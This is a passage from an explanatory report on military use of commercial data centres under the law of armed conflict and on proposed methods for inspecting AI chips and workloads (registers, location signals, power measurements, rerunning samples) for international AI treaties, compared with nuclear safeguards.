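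The American view makes some practical sense because an attacker usually can't tell which servers are civilian, and an army could otherwise protect its servers by placing them among civilian ones. But under that view, 200 military servers remove 9,800 civilian ones from the calculation, even though the owners of the civilian servers may not have known that the military was using the same site. The ICRC's view protects those owners better, but only if the attacker can identify purely civilian servers, which is difficult because cloud companies routinely run several customers' work on one machine.

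### Keeping military work apart

States at war must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of attacks. This duty doesn't fall directly on companies like Amazon. If a state neglects it, its enemy must still follow the rules on doubt and proportionality. States must do much of this work before a war. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians later.

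An army can stay out of shared data centres. South Korea built a dedicated data centre for defence documents and plans, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. An army that needs a commercial supplier can ask for separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If that isn't possible, it can avoid data centres that support hospitals or banks. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that putting military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target.

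The main objection to separation is that it reduces an army's capability. Israel argues that big technology companies provide storage and advanced chips that it couldn't otherwise obtain, and smaller countries are in an even weaker position. A private military data centre may also sit half empty in peacetime and run short of chips in a crisis, when a shared cloud could supply more within hours. The duty covers only feasible measures, and military success counts in deciding what is feasible, so a government can use these drawbacks to justify doing very little.

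An army that moves its computing into one labelled building makes civilians next door safer, but it also makes its own computers easier for an enemy to find and target, so commanders may prefer to share buildings with civilian users. Commanders are expected by law to accept some of that risk. They can reduce it by keeping backup copies elsewhere and by physically shielding generators and cooling units, which *Scientific American* also suggests for civilian operators.

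Even a country that completely separated its military computing from its civilian computing would have to persuade its enemy of this. In wartime, an enemy has little reason to accept a government's assurance about something the enemy can't see from above.

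## What inspection inside data centres could establish

In peacetime, a government that wants others to believe its assurances could let them inspect its data centres. No inspectorate for computing exists yet, but researchers have designed several, mostly to enforce possible treaties on training powerful AI models.

Such an inspectorate would need a list of a country's AI chips and the sites that hold them, and ways to check that the list is complete and that the chips ran the work their operators declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in much this way. The list shows how many chips there are, and the workload check shows what type of computation they ran. Neither shows what the computation was for, and most of the designs aren't meant to establish that.

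### Counting the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a register of chips, data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. It would start with a census of existing chips, drawn largely from chipmakers' records. Inspectors would then visit sites at random to confirm that each owner still had its registered chips. Scher and Thiergart would also install security cameras to check that counted chips don't leave the building. They think inspectors could start on this immediately if governments gave them access.

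Random checks are good at detecting when many chips are missing. If 1% of 100,000 registered chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 300 chips picked at random from the register would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 of the 100,000 were missing, the chance would be about 5%.

Timing a chip's replies can also show roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Because signals travel through optical fibre at a known speed, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A circle that size can include several countries, and a slow reply may only mean the network was busy. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

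Nvidia already offers a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's servers sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool to verify their chips for US government audits. It also promised to check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025.

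The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their chips, but it was still a bill in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted site audits, certificates from American companies or timed signals. The American chip industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, though its November announcement makes his account more plausible.

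### Is the list complete?

Inspectors who visit only registered sites won't find an unregistered one. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the few factories that make them. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across several data centres, which would make searching for very large buildings less useful.

Their argument is convincing for new chips, but companies have already sold millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found less in them about locating hidden chips than about supervising known ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a treaty covers smaller and smaller clusters. If factory tracking worked, though, inspectors would need to search a country thoroughly only once, when it joined. Any chips they missed would also become outdated, and their owners could not legally replace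 them.

That search would depend heavily on people who know where the chips are. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest rewarding informants, as American securities law does. After the bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016, three people who had reported misconduct there shared $83 million. An informant in a secret government data centre would take a far greater risk and might have no independent court to turn to. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the methods most ready for use, but call their effectiveness unclear.

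### What did the chips run?

Cameras can show that a rack of chips stayed in place all month, but not what the chips computed. Wasil and colleagues think site visits would probably detect forbidden training only if the chips also kept logs of their activity.

Electric current indicates more directly what the chips are doing. Training repeats similar steps in which the chips process some data and then adjust the model. Inference, which is using a finished model to answer requests, produces a different pattern of current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran seventeen AI models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their software recognised training with 97% accuracy, even in model families that were new to it. For one kind of disguised training, detection fell to between 48%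 and 88%, but rose when they added a second test.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried another approach on the same type of chip. Kimpson recorded the chip doing permitted work (inference and idling) and had software flag anything that looked different, instead of teaching it to recognise training. On the test day, the software caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

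At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise alarms together, as they should during a large training run. But Kimpson tested only one chip, with a very small model. The method also needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. Inspectors would notice if part of that work were missing, because the monitor would raise constant alarms, but if the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss training without any warning.

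*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can also detect hidden training when the chips work in step. The meter wouldn't need access to anyone's code, which should make it easier for operators to accept.

Network measurements could provide longer-lasting evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that make a hash of all data entering and leaving a group of chips. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. The operator would keep the data and, if inspectors asked later, would have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. The design has not been built, and it covers only chips that inspectors know about.

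Inspectors could then test samples of the declared work by running them again. For a training run, the operator might save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick one copy at random, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model, and none exists yet. Small differences between machines can also change the result slightly, so the two sides would have to agree on how closely the copies must match.

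Even if every sample matched, the chips might have done other work. Scher and Thiergart would therefore compare the chip-hours needed for the declared work with the chip-hours available. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator could account for 95%, 360,000 would be unexplained. At full speed, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly above the threshold above which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Chips run more slowly in practice, but a 5% gap at one medium-sized site would still be too large for inspectors to ignore.

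The chips themselves could also provide evidence. Some Nvidia chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they are running without revealing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as suitable for limited tasks on one chip, but not yet for the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips. Inspectors would also have to trust the chip's maker. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a separate secure processor to each chip, using a design that rival governments have checked.

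| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Companies keep records; an international register is only proposed | Quantity and declared location |
| Site visits | Export officials make some; treaty visits are only proposed | Quantity |
| Cameras | The equipment exists; treaty use is only proposed | That counted chips stay in place |
| Timed signals | Demonstrated, with a commercial location tool in use | Approximate location |
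| Power measurements | Demonstrated in laboratories | Type of computation |
| Network records | Proposed | Whether traffic matches declared work |
| Rerunning samples | Proposed | Whether the declared computation took place |
| Reports from the chip | Available for limited tasks | Type of computation |

None of these methods can verify end use.

### Wheat fields and air bases

Suppose a company declares that it is training a model to recognise objects in satellite pictures for crop surveys. Inspectors account for all its chips. The electrical current is consistent with training, the network records match the declaration, and rerunning a sample of the training reproduces the expected results. These checks support the company's account of what it is training, but none of them tests whether the model is for crop surveys.

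The company might give the finished model to a farm ministry to measure wheat fields. An air force could use the same model to look for aircraft, perhaps after brief extra training on labelled examples. If the pictures are the same size, the chips do almost the same work in both cases, in about the same time and with similar power.

Inspectors would learn more if they could see the training data. Labels such as "wheat" and "maize" would support the company's account, while "radar" and "missile launcher" would undermine it. But many labels fit both civilian and military uses. A model that recognises lorries and new roads could help plan either a harvest or an air strike, and a civilian mapping company would have good reason to label airfields.

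The military use may also happen outside the data centre. The company could send the air force a copy of the model, or just a list of coordinates. Aarne and Petrie write that maliciousness "is not an intrinsic property of the computation itself" and more often depends on what people do with the result. They doubt that a chip could even detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

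Contracts and payments would be better evidence, as purchase records were for UN inspectors in Iraq. They could show that the air force had paid for the model, though not what it did with it afterwards. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would require companies that rent out computers to check who their customers are. That omission is serious if the aim is to separate civilian from military use, but less so for treaties meant to stop anyone, civilian or military, from training a dangerous model.

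### Compared with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards and chip inspections both track something physical and scarce. In some ways chips are easier to account for, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while uranium can be a powder, a liquid or a gas and leaves small amounts behind in pipes. But uranium and plutonium emit radiation that instruments can detect, and an unpowered chip emits nothing distinctive.

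Uranium accounts and chip counts also measure different things. If someone removes 25 kilograms of uranium from a plant, inspectors can find the shortage by weighing what remains. Copying an AI model leaves the original and every chip in place, so inspectors could count the chips perfectly and still miss the transfer of the model, which is the most valuable thing in the building.

Past computing is also harder to detect than past uranium enrichment. Particles of enriched uranium can stay on a wall for years, as inspectors found in Iran. A computation changes electrical states that the next job overwrites, and the current it draws leaves no record unless someone is measuring it. Inspectors would therefore need equipment in place before the work began.

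Enrichment is also a rough guide to purpose, since a state with a stock of highly enriched uranium needs to explain why it has it. No measurement of a computation gives a similar warning. The size of a training run, for example, does not show its purpose, because a medical model might take far more computation than a model for finding air bases.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how well nuclear inspections had worked. It found no known major failure in the strongest systems, including IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol. However, these systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, and others may have gone undetected. Older inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors who visited only registered data centres would have the same weakness.

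Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checks on AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear ones. This is plausible for rules on the size of a training run, because chips and computing time are measurable. But it doesn't follow for end use, because nuclear inspectors mostly confirm that material is still there and rarely have to establish what a user did with a product.

### Three ways to design an inspectorate

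Scher and Thiergart's plan is the simplest to start because it relies first on counting chips and getting into buildings. They argue that people with enough access could do much of the work that technology can't yet do. The treaty that Scher later drafted with other colleagues would go further by putting chips in monitored sites and, at first, giving inspectors ongoing access to them. The treaty is meant to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, so its checks are mainly meant to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. An army could pass those checks while using an existing model to choose targets.

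Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence. Three are technical and come from features of the chips, network devices and physical sensors. The other three come from whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each kind would be enough to verify compliance on its own.

If each kind of evidence had a 30% chance of missing a violation, and the failures were independent, the chance that all six would miss it would be less than 0.1%. But Baker and colleagues call the six only "largely" independent, and some failures could easily occur together. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. With only three independent kinds, the chance would be nearly 3%.

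Baker and colleagues' scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for months. That includes training the most advanced models but excludes work like Chang Guang's, which used sixteen chips. They also warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

Aarne and Petrie propose checking military systems directly. A state would name the data centres or weapons covered by an agreement and fit them with the secure processors. A military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only a short statement that it had followed the agreed rules. A drone's processor might be used to prove that the drone's software required a person's approval before an attack.

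Because the state has declared these systems military, inspectors don't have to work out their end use. They only have to check that the systems follow the rules. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the idea is speculative. A state could stop providing proof at any time, and someone might replace a drone's chip when war began.

An agreement limited to named systems would also miss military work on civilian chips. Aarne and Petrie would extend the checks to civilian data centres if states worried about this, although they think intelligence agencies might find the important military sites. That seems optimistic when an army rents computing. A search for military buildings could not have revealed the Israeli army's use of a Dutch data centre. Checks on civilian chips could detect particular activities, such as training on dangerous biological data, but could not distinguish crop surveys from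 military targeting.

### Secrecy, spying and cost

Armed forces would object to foreign inspectors near their computers, because even the amount of computing power they have could be a secret. Short statements from a sealed site would reveal less than a visit. States have also accepted intrusive measures before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

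A treaty could instead exempt defence sites, but then a state could do forbidden work there. If each side could keep 50,000 H100s in exempt buildings, either side could run its chips at full speed and exceed the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than six hours. Such an exemption would therefore make little sense in a treaty meant to stop training above that limit everywhere.

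Inspection makes more sense if the aim is to keep military work out of civilian data centres. Armed forces could move their computing into separate, declared buildings, and inspectors could count the chips going in without seeing what they did. Each side would then know the upper limit of the other's computing power in those buildings. Inspectors could concentrate on civilian sites and ask for their customer records. Separation would also help states meet their legal duty to protect civilians, but its value as evidence would depend on armies not also renting civilian chips.

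Companies have their own secrets to protect, since a thief could copy a model that cost billions to train. Scher and colleagues admit that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Rerunning work in a trusted data centre would reduce the risk, and metering a power cable would reveal less than giving an inspector access to the code.

Rivals may also distrust the monitoring equipment. China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether its location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies that they could. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that requiring such features by law could make chips less secure. A timed signal needs only the chip's identity and a clock,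 so engineers could keep that function small enough for outsiders to examine. China has more reason to distrust a program on the server that reports to an American company.

A register of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker argued in 2023 that states could tolerate disclosing locations, since nearly all had done so for their nuclear power sites. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since attacked commercial data centres. The largest sites are already visible in satellite images, so listing them would reveal little. A list that also recorded which buildings held military chips would be much more useful to an attacker, so governments would have good reason to keep that part confidential.

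Cost may be a smaller obstacle. Baker's rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs would be no higher than those of nuclear safeguards if the rules covered only large-scale AI development. A Georgetown University research centre found that signals were the cheapest way to check chip locations, according to Infobae. Repeating 1% of a declared training run would add only about 1% to the computing required. Costs would rise quickly if a treaty covered clusters of 16 chips, because inspectors would have thousands more sites to visit.
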